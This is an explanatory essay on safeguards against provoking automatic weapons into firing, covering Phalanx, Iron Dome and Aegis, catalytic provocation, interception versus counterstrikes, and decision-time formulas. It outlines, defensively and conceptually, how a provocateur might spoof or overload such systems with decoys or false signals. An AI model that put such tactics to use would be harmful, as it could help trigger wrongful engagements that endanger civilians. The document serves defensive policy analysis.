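# Safeguards against provoked automatic weapons fire

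## How an automatic weapon can be provoked into firing

Provoked automated engagement occurs when someone deliberately creates the conditions that trigger an automatic or autonomous weapon to fire. "Automatic" here describes a weapon that detects a threat with its own sensors, compares the detection with stored rules, and fires with little or no human decision at that moment, not a machine gun. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a crew to handle. An adversary looking for a pretext, or an outsider who would gain from a war between two others, might try to set one off. Safeguards have to prevent that without disabling the defence.

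### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is the clearest example. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, aboard the carrier Coral Sea, as a last defence against missiles that get past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets on its own, firing 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, and then checks whether it has destroyed them. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reduces the targeting rules to whether an object is getting closer, whether it will hit the defended point if it keeps to its predicted path, and how fast it is moving. These rules don't consider who launched the object. Phalanx engages only objects that are heading for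 the ship within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust by hand.

Larger air defences work on the same principle over a wider area. They include Israel's Iron Dome, the American Patriot and Aegis, the combat system that runs the sensors and weapons of many US warships. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences of some kind. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles shoot at incoming anti-tank missiles and have even less time to react. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. Designers therefore make these systems fire without human approval of each shot.

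Loitering munitions are attack weapons, drones that circle over an area and dive on a target when they find one. *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability* reports that manufacturers advertise most of them as needing an operator's authorisation for each strike. The usual exception is the Israeli Harpy, which flies to a preset area, searches for radar emissions and attacks the source. In 2017 SIPRI found four operational types, all Israeli, that could complete the whole sequence alone, and their users seemed to reserve that mode for attacks on air-defence radars. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) still lists Harpy-class munitions with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as weapons that can, under defined conditions, choose and engage a target without a person triggering each shot.

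A weapon's mode determines how much control a person has over its firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, whereas with a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless a person stops it. US policy adds a further category, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes as "human out of the loop", in which the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Many air defences can run in either of the first two modes, and a crew may change the mode when a threat looks imminent.

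A human on the loop may provide little supervision. Leys (2018) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that crews can set Phalanx to fire automatically because waiting for someone to approve a shot at an incoming missile could mean losing the ship. Official statements do not always make the level of supervision clear. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities. But three months earlier the Congressional Research Service (2026) had explained that the department's requirement of human judgment does not mean a human must be in the loop. A commander can assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon, and leave it to operate by itself. An assessment of a design should therefore consider which mode the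 weapon will be in when it is provoked.

Requiring human approval does not guarantee a sound decision either. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but officers who were under stress and expecting an attack mistook it for a descending fighter.

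### Why a fixed trigger invites provocation

Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party sets off between two others while staying out of it. They feared that a small or new nuclear power would start one between the United States and the Soviet Union. The economist Thomas Schelling listed third-party "mischief" alongside accidents and false alarms in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), and Kobe (1962) developed the idea in *A theory of catalytic war*. No such war came, and many analysts concluded that the scheme was unworkable. Johnson (2021) reopened the question in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, arguing that AI and related technology put catalytic action within reach of groups that could never build a bomb. In a later article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he described a "double-sided" attack,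 which strikes both countries and leaves each convinced that the other did it. His scenarios are invented, and most of them depend on leaders acting on false information. A third party that provoked an automatic weapon into firing would not need to deceive a leader first.

The shared term for such an act is catalytic provocation, meaning an act by a third party that is meant to make two others fight. The provocateur may also be one of the rivals, who wants the other to be seen firing first.

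Schelling insisted that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident or act of mischief matters because of what somebody then decides. With an automatic weapon, somebody has made the first of those decisions in advance, as a rule for when to fire, and a provocateur only has to create the conditions that trigger it. A human commander may hesitate, telephone someone, or notice that the attack makes no sense. A rule-based system can only follow its rules, and *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) observed that such systems often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee. A provocation is one of these situations, prepared by an opponent with the rule in mind.

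Leys argued that making an autonomous weapon perfectly predictable makes it vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy. In an extreme case he described, the United States might place weapons in South Korea that strike the North once enough troops cross the border, and program them to cut off contact with their commanders at that moment so that nobody could call them off. Leys worried that a computer glitch or a large military exercise would start the war. Anyone able to fake a troop crossing could also start it. Making the weapon less predictable is a poor remedy, because its own side would not know when it might fire the first shot. It seems better to keep the trigger simple and limit the response it can set off.

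An adversary might provoke an automatic weapon into firing to push US forces out of a host country, not only to start a war. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The aim, as the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) summarised it, was to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week later the senator, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded US systems to trigger incidents deliberately (Gallego 2026). He reasoned that if an American weapon killed allied soldiers or local civilians, the host government might restrict or withdraw US access, bases or overflight rights, which gives an adversary who wants the Americans gone a motive to cause such an incident.

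The letter contains no example of anyone having tried this. Its questions include whether the department has assessed the possibility and whether it has briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. The letter is persuasive as an argument from motive, and it implies that a provocateur would need to achieve much less, because one wrongful engagement in the right country might be enough even if neither side retaliated.

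### Three kinds of provocation

Someone can use a false signal to make sensors report an attack that is not happening. Schelling mentioned the worry that the same mistake could happen by accident, if seagulls or meteors looked like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen.

In a misattributed attack, the attacker makes a real strike look like someone else's work. This can be hard to rule out. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, drones hit the airport in Nakhchivan, an Azerbaijani territory on the Iranian border, and injured two civilians. Azerbaijan's president blamed Iran and called the strike an act of terror. Iran denied it, and its foreign ministry spokesman suggested that some of the reported attacks on Azerbaijan, Turkey and Cyprus "may have been staged", as bne IntelliNews reported in *Iran denies striking Turkey, Azerbaijan and Cyprus, says 'false flag'* (2026). The denial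 is weak evidence, because Tehran would presumably have issued one whether or not it had launched the drones. The type of drone is also weak evidence. The drones were of the Shahed type, an Iranian design that Russia has also had since 2022 and of which the United States reportedly has its own copy, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Azerbaijan's president calls Iranian drone strikes act of terror* (2026).

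A mistake about who launched the drone strike could have quickly drawn in other countries. RFE/RL noted in *Aliyev Calls Iran Drone Strike In Azerbaijan's Nakhchivan Region 'Act Of Terror'* that Turkey and Azerbaijan have a pact to consult and act together if a third state threatens either of them. Turkey also belongs to NATO.

A baited overreaction starts with a real, small and correctly attributed attack, which the attacker intends to draw a disproportionate reply. The exchange of 10 February 2018 shows how far a small incident can escalate, though the drone flight that began it was probably not bait. According to The Forge, an Australian defence journal, an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down and then struck the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, Israel hit Syrian air defences and military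 positions near Damascus, and the exchange stopped only when Russia intervened. The journal explains the drone flight as Iranian risk-taking with an uncrewed aircraft. Israeli leaders chose to strike the airbase, but a weapon with a standing rule to hit the launch site would have done so without anyone deciding to.

The three kinds differ in what a sensor can do about them. Good sensors can establish that a missile exists, where it is going and sometimes where it came from, but not who sent it or why. Identification equipment on air defences cannot identify an enemy sender either, because it can positively identify only friendly aircraft, and anything that fails to answer remains unknown. The launch point is weak evidence of who sent a weapon. A radar that traced the 2018 drone back to its airfield would have pointed to Syria, but the drone was Iranian.

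An automatic weapon can shoot down a missile without knowing who sent it, but it must know in order to strike back justly, and attribution is slow. Germany named Russia as the author of a failed drone attack on Leipzig airport only after a federal investigation, i24NEWS reported in *Russia behind failed Leipzig airport drone attack, Germany says following investigation* (2026). The investigators based their conclusion on a "professional" level of technical expertise that they believed could only indicate Russian involvement. No fire-control computer makes that kind of judgment about people and capabilities in the seconds before impact. Better sensors therefore help a great deal against false signals but very little against the other two kinds, where the attack is genuine.

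### The two errors

Every safeguard trades the risk of firing when one should not against the risk of failing to fire when one should. Schelling described this choice for nuclear forces that have fifteen minutes to react. They can respond at once and risk starting a war over a false alarm, or wait and risk being destroyed if the alarm is real.

Whether an automatic weapon should fire depends on the probability *p* that an attack is real, the loss *M* from failing to fire at a real attack, and the loss *F* from firing when there is none. Firing has the lower expected loss when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If losing a ship would be 99 times as bad as shooting at nothing, the ship's gun should fire whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1 per cent. That rule is sensible for a ship's last defence, but it means a provocateur needs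 only slight evidence of an attack to make the gun fire.

Both *F* and *p* change for a counterstrike. *F* now includes a war with a country that may have done nothing, so the threshold rises steeply. *p* must be the probability that that country launched the attack, which radar cannot measure. Even this test does not catch baited overreaction, because the attribution is correct and the mistake is the size of the response.

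Schelling's remedy was to reduce the loss from waiting. A force that can survive a first strike has a smaller *M*, can demand better evidence before it acts, and gives a nervous opponent less reason to attack early. A ship with an inbound missile seconds away has no such option, so its designers need safeguards that take little time. The table rates the main ones against each kind of provocation and lists the drawback of each in a real attack.

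| Safeguard | False signal | Misattributed attack | Baited overreaction | Cost in a real, fast attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire for interception only, never for counterstrikes | Limits the damage | Strong | Strong | Slower retaliation |
| Corroboration: more than one source must report the threat | Strong | None | None | Lost seconds; a missed attack if one sensor fails |
| Hold-fire window: a set wait before firing | Some | Some, if evidence about the sender arrives | Some | Less time to intercept |
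| Geofence: no fire outside a stored boundary | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the spread | Attackers beyond the boundary go untouched |
| Human confirmation before an escalatory response | Some | Some | Strong, given time to think | Delay |
| Circuit breaker: automatic fire stops past a threshold | Little against the first shot | Little against the first shot | Strong against a growing exchange | May halt the defence during a mass attack |
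| Abort and self-deactivation | Some, if someone spots the error in time | Some, if doubts arise in time | Some | The weapon may quit too early |
| Engagement recorder: a protected log | Evidence afterwards | Evidence afterwards | Evidence afterwards | Almost none |

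## Separating interception from counterstrikes

Designers of safeguards for an automatic weapon must first decide which responses it may make on its own. One proposal would automate interception, meaning fire at an incoming missile, drone, shell or aircraft, and leave counterstrikes to people. A counterstrike is fire at the place or force from which an attack seems to have come.

US policy comes close to this division without stating it. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they engage "materiel targets" to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks on a base, ship or vehicle with people in it. (A saturation attack has more missiles or drones at once than the defence can handle.) A weapon that selected and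 struck launch sites would not be intercepting anything, so it would presumably need approval, which the three officials could still grant.

The exemption is worded more loosely for uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It covers supervised weapons used "for defending" them and does not mention interception, so a gun that fired back at a drone boat's attacker might be exempt from the review. The president ordered a revision in June 2026, so a designer would need to check the current text.

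### Four tests for automatic fire

The case for separating interception from counterstrikes rests on where the effect lands, whether people are likely to be there, whether the effect is reversible, and what the defender loses by waiting. The first three determine *F*, the loss from firing when one should not. The last determines *M*, the loss from failing to fire at a real attack.

Intercepting a rocket does well on all of these criteria. The interceptor explodes in the air, usually over the side it protects, although debris or a stray missile may come down across a border. The rocket carries nobody, and waiting means letting a real rocket land. The shot is also partly reversible. In November 2015, gunfire inside Gaza caused an Iron Dome battery at Ashkelon to launch an interceptor, which exploded in midair once it was clear that it had no target, according to Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron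 Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015).

A counterstrike lands on someone else's territory, where there may be a launcher crew and often people living nearby. Nobody can recall an artillery shell. Delaying a counterstrike also usually does less harm than delaying an interception, because the rocket that revealed the launch site is already in the air and hitting the launcher can only prevent later launches.

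In the clash of February 2018, Israel ended the danger from an Iranian drone by shooting it down. Israel then lost an F-16 in its raid on the drone's launch site, the first warplane it had lost to Syrian air defences in decades (Morley, 2018, *Israel strikes targets in Syria after fighter jet shot down*).

### How one radar track serves both responses

A defence against rockets or mortars starts with a radar that detects the object and measures its position many times in quick succession. A computer uses those measurements to calculate the object's speed and direction and estimate its path. A mortar shell, or a rocket whose motor has burned out, moves much like a thrown stone, so a few seconds of tracking are enough to estimate where it will land.

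Suppose the radar finds a shell at height *h*, rising at speed *w* and moving horizontally at speed *u*. If one ignores air resistance and assumes flat ground, its height after *t* seconds is *h* + *wt* − ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The shell is at ground level when that expression equals zero, which happens at two times:

*t* = (*w* ± √(*w*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

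The positive answer is the time until impact, and the negative one is the time of launch, counted backwards from now. Multiplying each by *u* gives the distances to the impact point ahead and the launch point behind.

A shell at 2,000 metres, rising at 100 metres per second and travelling horizontally at 250, lands about 33 seconds later and 8.2 kilometres further on. It was launched about 12 seconds earlier and 3.1 kilometres back. An error of one metre per second in the measured horizontal speed shifts the calculated impact point by about 33 metres and the launch point by about 12. Real systems also have to allow for air resistance, wind and the height of the ground. Rockets are harder to trace back than mortar shells because their motors fire during the first part of the flight.

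Iron Dome's computer compares a rocket's predicted impact point with a map of what the battery protects. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the system lets it fall. If it is heading for a town, the computer works out a point on its path that an interceptor can reach in time, and the battery fires. People make most of their decisions beforehand, when they set the sensitivity, the protected areas and the firing mode. During the rocket's flight they can do little more than approve or veto the interception.

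By then the same computer has also calculated the coordinates of the launch point. Under the proposed division, an officer checks them against other evidence before ordering any fire. Neither the radar nor the mathematics requires this check, so an army with a data link from the radar to its artillery could remove it with a software change. The guns would then fire at the launch point automatically, just as the interceptors fire at the rocket.

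An army that wants a human decision between interception and counterstrike has to design its systems to require one. The simplest way is to have no direct link between the air-defence computer and the artillery, so that somebody must enter the coordinates by hand. This delays the counterstrike by seconds and introduces typing errors, but it also means that a fault or an intruder in the air-defence computer cannot fire the artillery.

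### A false interception over Gaza

On the night of 25 March 2018, during a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza, Iron Dome batteries in southern Israel launched interceptors although no rocket had been fired. According to Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, the system had mistaken automatic gunfire for rockets heading towards the community of Zikim, and the sirens sent thousands of people to shelters. The army had made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border. Brigadier General Tzvika Haimovitch, the head of Israel's air defences, denied any human or technical error and said that what the system detected "acted like a ballistic missile in every way" (Ahronheim, 2018, *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*).

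Gross reported about 20 interceptors at $50,000 each, Ahronheim reported ten at the same price, and Guttman (2018), in *IDF official*, reported ten at $100,000 each. The total cost was therefore between $500,000 and $1 million, which is small compared with the damage from a rocket hitting a town. Under the expected-loss rule, a defence that occasionally fires at nothing may be set correctly.

A provocateur could make the mistake much more harmful by triggering it repeatedly. Business Insider observed that cheap machine-gun fire would be a very efficient way to use up Israeli interceptors. Hamas probably did not mean to trigger any interceptors that night, but the 2015 launch had already shown that gunfire could. An attacker might empty the batteries this way shortly before firing rockets. Residents may also learn to ignore sirens after repeated false alarms, as Gross pointed out.

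The false alarm would have been far worse with an automatic counterstrike, because artillery linked to the same computer would have shelled the supposed launch point of a nonexistent rocket in the middle of a Hamas exercise.

People did order a counterstrike, however, and Israeli tank shells hit two Hamas positions in northern Gaza that night. The army had announced soon after the launches that there had been no barrage, but Ynet's *Iron Dome interceptor barrage* placed the first reports of tank fire about two hours after the alarm. Gross inferred from the army's statement that the army may have wrongly believed the exercise was aimed at Israel. Reserving counterstrikes for people gives them time to find out what happened, but does not ensure that they use it well.

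### An interception that killed a third country's crew

Six months later, an interception with real aircraft nearby went much worse. On 17 September 2018, a Syrian S-200 missile shot down an Il-20 reconnaissance plane belonging to Russia, Syria's ally, off Latakia, killing all 15 people aboard. Israeli jets were attacking targets in the area at the time, according to CSIS's *Syrian Air Defenses Shoot Down Russian Aircraft*.

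Russia's defence ministry blamed Israel, saying that four F-16s had come in low from the Mediterranean and used the Il-20 as cover, and that it reflected far more radar energy than an F-16, TASS reported. The S-200's missiles home in on reflected radar, so a big aircraft near a small one can draw the missile. Israel replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the Syrians fired. The ministry disputed this, saying that the F-16s did not leave the area until ten minutes after learning of the loss, according to Israel Defense's *Russia*, an account of the ministry's inquiry. President Putin was milder and spoke of "a chain of tragic accidental circumstances", according to *EVERYTHING WE KNOW ABOUT THE RUSSIAN Il-20M SHOT DOWN* (Demerly and Cenciotti, 2018).

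A crew operates the S-200, a Soviet design from the 1960s, so this is not a case of automatic fire. It still disproves the unqualified claim that interception is safe to automate, because a defensive missile fired in response to a real attack killed 15 people from a country that was not attacking Syria. If Russia's account is right, a provocateur could copy the method by staging a real raid close to a third country's aircraft so that the defence hits the wrong one. If Israel's account is right, the battery fired after the attackers had gone, which an automatic system with delayed or unclear radar data might also do.

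Israel also faced consequences, although it had not fired the missile. Russia announced that it would send Syria the more modern S-300 and automated control systems that would guarantee the identification of Russian aircraft, according to Israel Defense's *Russia to Send S-300 Air Defense System to Syria*. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018), an analysis of open sources, concluded that the equipment arrived within about two weeks of the loss and would make Israeli aircraft more vulnerable.

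Better identification of Russian aircraft would not protect other aircraft. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, recorded another episode in which Syrian batteries fired during an Israeli attack and, according to Russia, an Airbus A320 had to be escorted out of danger. The Russian military again accused Israel of using an aircraft as cover.

### Crewed and uncrewed targets

It seems right to limit automatic interception to targets that cannot have a crew. The American exemption for "materiel targets" does not clearly do this, since an aircraft is materiel whether or not anyone is inside. A better rule would use properties that radar can measure, such as trajectory and speed. No crewed aircraft follows the falling arc of a mortar shell, and few objects that dive at a ship at several times the speed of sound have a pilot. The adjustable speed limits on Phalanx are a crude version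 of this rule. A person would have to approve firing on anything that might be an airliner, a transport or a reconnaissance plane.

Cruise missiles and drones make this harder. A cruise missile can fly at an airliner's speed, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose a height and route that make it look like one. The defence then loses the seconds it takes to get approval. A Shahed-type drone is much smaller than a light aircraft but flies at roughly the same speed, and radar estimates of size can mislead, as the Il-20 case suggests.

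Drone defence is moving towards faster fire. In October 2026 the company Powerus presented its Guardian 3 interceptors, which launch as soon as the system detects a threat, according to *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (Terrill, 2026). Launching immediately may be reasonable if the interceptor can break off its attack, because someone could check whether the target has a pilot while the interceptor is in flight. Otherwise, the decision to launch is final.

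Official incentives also favour faster fire. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The instruction covers permission to use the weapons, not decisions made seconds before a shot. But an organisation that records the risk of waiting and not the risk of firing wrongly will tend to approve faster fire than the evidence supports. Recording both risks would easily correct this.

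### Launchers that escape

Keeping people in charge of counterstrikes has a military disadvantage, because the delay gives attackers time to escape. A truck-mounted launcher or a mortar team can leave within minutes of firing. A truck averaging 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 1.4 square kilometres after one minute, and about 35 square kilometres after five. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but the area still grows with the square of the delay, so a counterstrike that waits for a person may hit an empty field or people living nearby. Meanwhile, the launcher can reload and fire from somewhere else.

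An automatic counterstrike might hit a launcher before it escapes, but the defender loses little by letting the launcher go if interceptors can stop the next salvo. During a saturation attack, which aims to overwhelm the interceptors, each surviving launcher matters more, and the pressure to automate counterstrikes is greatest.

A faster counterstrike is less effective against a careful provocateur. For example, someone who wants Israel to strike Syria can leave a rocket on a timer in Syrian territory and be far away when it fires. Even an instant counterstrike would then hit only the launcher and people living nearby, before anyone had asked who put the rocket there.

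Defenders can also delay a strike until they have identified the force responsible. In one incident, Syria fired a missile at an Israeli aircraft on a reconnaissance flight over Lebanon, and two hours later Israel hit the battery, about 50 kilometres east of Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat quoted an Israeli military spokesman as saying that intelligence had shown the Syrian government controlled the battery. The two hours gave Israel enough time to establish who was responsible and inform the Russians while the battery was still in place.

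That reply works best against a state with large, recognisable equipment, and Israel also had the aircraft and intelligence to carry it out. It works poorly against four men with a mortar. A late strike can punish an attacker and discourage the next attack, but it cannot stop the salvo in progress. A defence that leaves counterstrike decisions to people therefore needs enough interceptors to stop a salvo.

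Interception may itself draw a counterstrike. In another incident that Crisis Group recorded, a Syrian anti-aircraft missile fired in defence against an Israeli attack exploded in midair, and Israel responded by striking Syrian radars and batteries.

### Weapons built so that they can only defend

Some writers have proposed building the division between defence and attack into the weapon itself. Drexler's *Engines Of Creation* (1986), a book mainly about molecular-scale machines, introduced the term "active shield" for an automated system that protects without threatening. Drexler first imagined tiny machines that would fight dangerous self-copying ones, much as white blood cells fight bacteria. He then applied the idea to missile defence in space. His shield would detect the launch of something like a thousand missiles, judge that it looked like a first strike, and try to destroy the missiles.

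Because the shield would fire only at massive launches, its owner could not use it to shoot down a rival's satellites or blockade space. Drexler suggested making it unable to distinguish between attacking sides and removing it from any general's daily command. It would then be an obstacle to everyone's missiles, like a sea or a mountain range. This addresses the common worry that a country protected from retaliation by missile defence may be more willing to attack. The high threshold would also keep the shield from responding to a burst of gunfire or a single rocket sent as bait, but it would not respond to a single real missile either. Drexler left open whether such a system was practical with the technology of the time.

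Patell and Guest (2026) took up the idea in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their active shields are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, such as one that can fire only after an adversary has attacked. This is broader than Drexler's missile shield because it could include a weapon that strikes back. A false attack would make Drexler's shield shoot at nothing, but it could unlock a retaliatory weapon and point it at a country that had not attacked.

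Patell and Guest argued that such weapons would reassure a rival only if it was confident that the limits were real, that the owner could not remove them, and that the owner was not building replacements without them. The weapons would also have to make up a large enough part of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with the rest. They would need to resist deception by either side, since the owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each government would also have a reason to propose triggers that it secretly knew how to fool.

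To address the problem of trust, Drexler proposed letting other countries inspect key designs, components and production steps, or having rivals build the shield together. An inspection might show what a weapon was that day, but it would be less convincing about a restriction in software, because a small change could turn a rocket defence into an automatic counterstrike system. Patell and Guest cited the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons as a partial precedent, but those locks restrain individuals and leave the government that owns the weapons free to use them.

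They thought a narrower limit, such as a boundary outside which a weapon will not work, would be easier to agree on and harder to fool, because the weapon only has to determine its own position, not whether a war has begun. They also argued that an imperfect limit can still be useful if it makes a first strike likely to fail.

Physical limits are probably the most believable safeguards. A gun with a range as short as that of Phalanx cannot hit a launch site hundreds of kilometres away, whatever its software does, and an inspector can confirm this by examining the gun. But a rival would still have to consider every longer-range missile and bomber in the same arsenal.

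## Calculating the time available to decide

Any safeguard that makes a weapon wait uses up part of the weapon's time budget, the seconds between detecting a threat and the last useful moment to launch an interceptor. A designer can estimate this budget from the distance at which the radar detects the threat, the speeds of the threat and the interceptor, and how close the threat may come before the interceptor has to hit it.

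### The formula

Suppose a radar at the defended point detects a threat at distance *D*, approaching at speed *v*. An interceptor with speed *u* must hit it no closer than distance *m*. The threat has to fly *D* − *m* to reach the last acceptable meeting point, which takes (*D* − *m*)/*v* seconds. The interceptor has to fly *m* from the other direction to reach the same point, which takes *m*/*u* seconds. The defender can wait for the difference between the two:

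*t* = (*D* − *m*)/*v* − *m*/*u*

Putting everything over *v* gives an equivalent form:

*t* = (*D* − *m*(*u* + *v*)/*u*) / *v*

The term *m*(*u* + *v*)/*u* is the threat's distance at the last useful moment to launch. It equals *m* plus the distance the threat covers while the interceptor is in the air. If the radar first detects the threat closer than that, *t* is negative and even an immediate launch would be too late.

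The formula assumes that the threat flies straight at the defended point at a constant speed, and that the interceptor starts from that point at full speed. In practice, the interceptor needs time to leave its launcher and accelerate, and the radar needs several measurements to predict the threat's path, so the time available to decide is usually shorter than the formula gives.

The numbers in the table are invented and describe no fielded system. The interceptor flies at 1 kilometre per second and must hit the threat at least 2 kilometres away. The subsonic missile takes about 77 seconds to get from 25 kilometres to 2, and the interceptor takes 2 seconds to reach it there, which leaves about 75 seconds to decide. The last two columns assume a safeguard, such as an operator's approval, that takes 10 seconds for each threat.

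| Threat | Speed (km/s) | Detected at (km) | Time budget | Share used by a 10-second safeguard | Simultaneous threats one operator can clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile | 0.3 | 25 | 75 s | 13% | 7 |
| Supersonic missile | 0.9 | 25 | 24 s | 42% | 2 |
| Slow drone | 0.05 | 15 | 258 s | 4% | 25 |

Both missiles appear at 25 kilometres because the curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects from a ship's radar. A common approximation for the radar horizon in kilometres is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's and target's heights in metres. An antenna 16 metres up can detect a missile 4 metres above the waves at about 25 kilometres, however powerful the radar is. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 234 kilometres. If it could pass its data to the ship, the time available to decide about the supersonic missile would rise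 from 24 seconds to more than four minutes.

Earlier detection is therefore often the best way to gain time for a safeguard. To gain 10 seconds, the defender has to detect the supersonic missile 9 kilometres farther out, the subsonic missile 3 kilometres, and the drone only half a kilometre.

### Outer and inner defences

A ship's crew would rather not let a missile come within 2 kilometres. If they want to hit the subsonic missile at 13 kilometres, the formula gives a budget of 27 seconds instead of 75, and a 10-second safeguard uses more than a third of it. Each layer of a defence has its own value of *m* and so its own budget. A delay in the outer layer may leave the defender no time for a second shot, but an inner layer can still intercept missiles that get through.

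The USS Gravely, a US destroyer in the Red Sea, needed that inner layer early in 2024. A cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls part of Yemen, came within a mile of the ship before its automated close-in gun shot the missile down. Officials told CNN that destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to Style Magazine's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. At the invented speed of 0.3 kilometres per second, a missile would cross the seven miles between those distances in about 38 seconds.

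Putting the slower checks in the outer layer and leaving the inner one automatic makes sense, but a provocateur can exploit it. A false signal that looks like a supersonic missile first detected at 10 kilometres leaves about 7 seconds to decide. If the weapon skips a 10-second check when time is short, the provocateur only has to make the false missile appear too late for the check. The designer can accept this for a gun that shoots at the missile itself, but no weapon that fires at the supposed launcher should be allowed to skip the check for lack of time.

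### How long crews have taken

Commander Jeremy Robertson of the USS Carney told reporters that his crew took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" to respond to a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time they had to detect the missile, work out whether it was coming towards them and whether they could reach it, and make sure that nobody was out on deck.

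Robertson's 9 to 20 seconds is how long the crew took to do its work. The time available has to cover this work as well as any new safeguard. If a crew took equally long over the hypothetical supersonic missile, between 4 and 15 seconds would remain, and a further 10-second check would fit only when the crew was quick. Some of the crew's work is already a safeguard, since checking whether a missile is inbound would also expose some false alarms. A new check adds no time if it runs while the crew is doing something else. For example, a second sensor can search for the missile while sailors clear the deck.

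Other accounts from the same campaign are vaguer but agree. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reports that crews often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon. *The US Navy is in its longest sea battle*, a story by Associated Press reporters aboard the USS Laboon that ran in The Christian Science Monitor, says the ship's sailors sometimes had seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and open fire. This suggests that crews can consult another ship even when they have very little time. Neither account gives a detection distance or a missile's speed, so they cannot be used to test the formula directly.

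### Why numbers exhaust a human check

The last column of the table is the time budget divided by 10 seconds per decision, rounded down. An operator with 75 seconds to respond to subsonic missiles can therefore make seven decisions. If eight missiles appear at once, the eighth approval comes too late, even though the operator would have had plenty of time to consider any one of them alone. Robertson's figures, which cover the work of a whole team, suggest that 10 seconds may be optimistic. At 20 seconds per decision, one operator could decide on three subsonic missiles, one supersonic missile or 12 drones.

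Slow threats give the operator more time to work through a simultaneous attack, but the extra time helps less in a prolonged one. An operator who takes 10 seconds per decision can handle six threats a minute, whether they are drones or missiles, and any faster arrival rate creates a queue. If the radar detects a new threat every *a* seconds and each decision takes *c* seconds, with *c* greater than *a*, the operator decides in time for roughly the first (*t* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*) threats. With slow drones appearing every five seconds, the operator approves fire against the first 50 in time. The 51st appears just over four minutes into the attack, and its approval comes too late.

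The total number of weapons is therefore a poor guide to whether a human check can keep up with an attack. The U.S. Navy called the Carney's action on 19 October 2023 the most intense by one of its warships since the Second World War. The ship shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over 10 hours, an average of one every 32 minutes. In May 2026 Russia sent 1,560 drones at Ukraine in 36 hours, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026), which is still only one every 83 seconds across the whole country. At 10 seconds each, the decisions would take one person about four hours and 20 minutes in total. But attackers do not space their drones evenly. If 100 of them reach one region together, even the slow drones in the table would require four operators working without a pause.

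Decoys make the problem worse, because an operator has to spend as long on a cheap decoy as on an armed drone. Ukrainska Pravda cited a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia planned to build 60,000 long-range strike drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. A crew that cannot keep up will be tempted to switch its weapons to automatic fire. A provocateur could therefore send decoys first to overload the operators, then send the aircraft or false signal meant to trigger an automatic shot.

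More operators would help, if they can divide the threats without missing any or approving the same one twice. The system can also put the most urgent decisions first, so that an operator decides about a fast missile before a drone that is still four minutes away. Another option is to let one approval cover a group, such as every object on the same course at the same speed. Group approval saves the most time, but an operator approving 40 drones at once might not notice that one is a light aircraft, and people make more errors when rushed.

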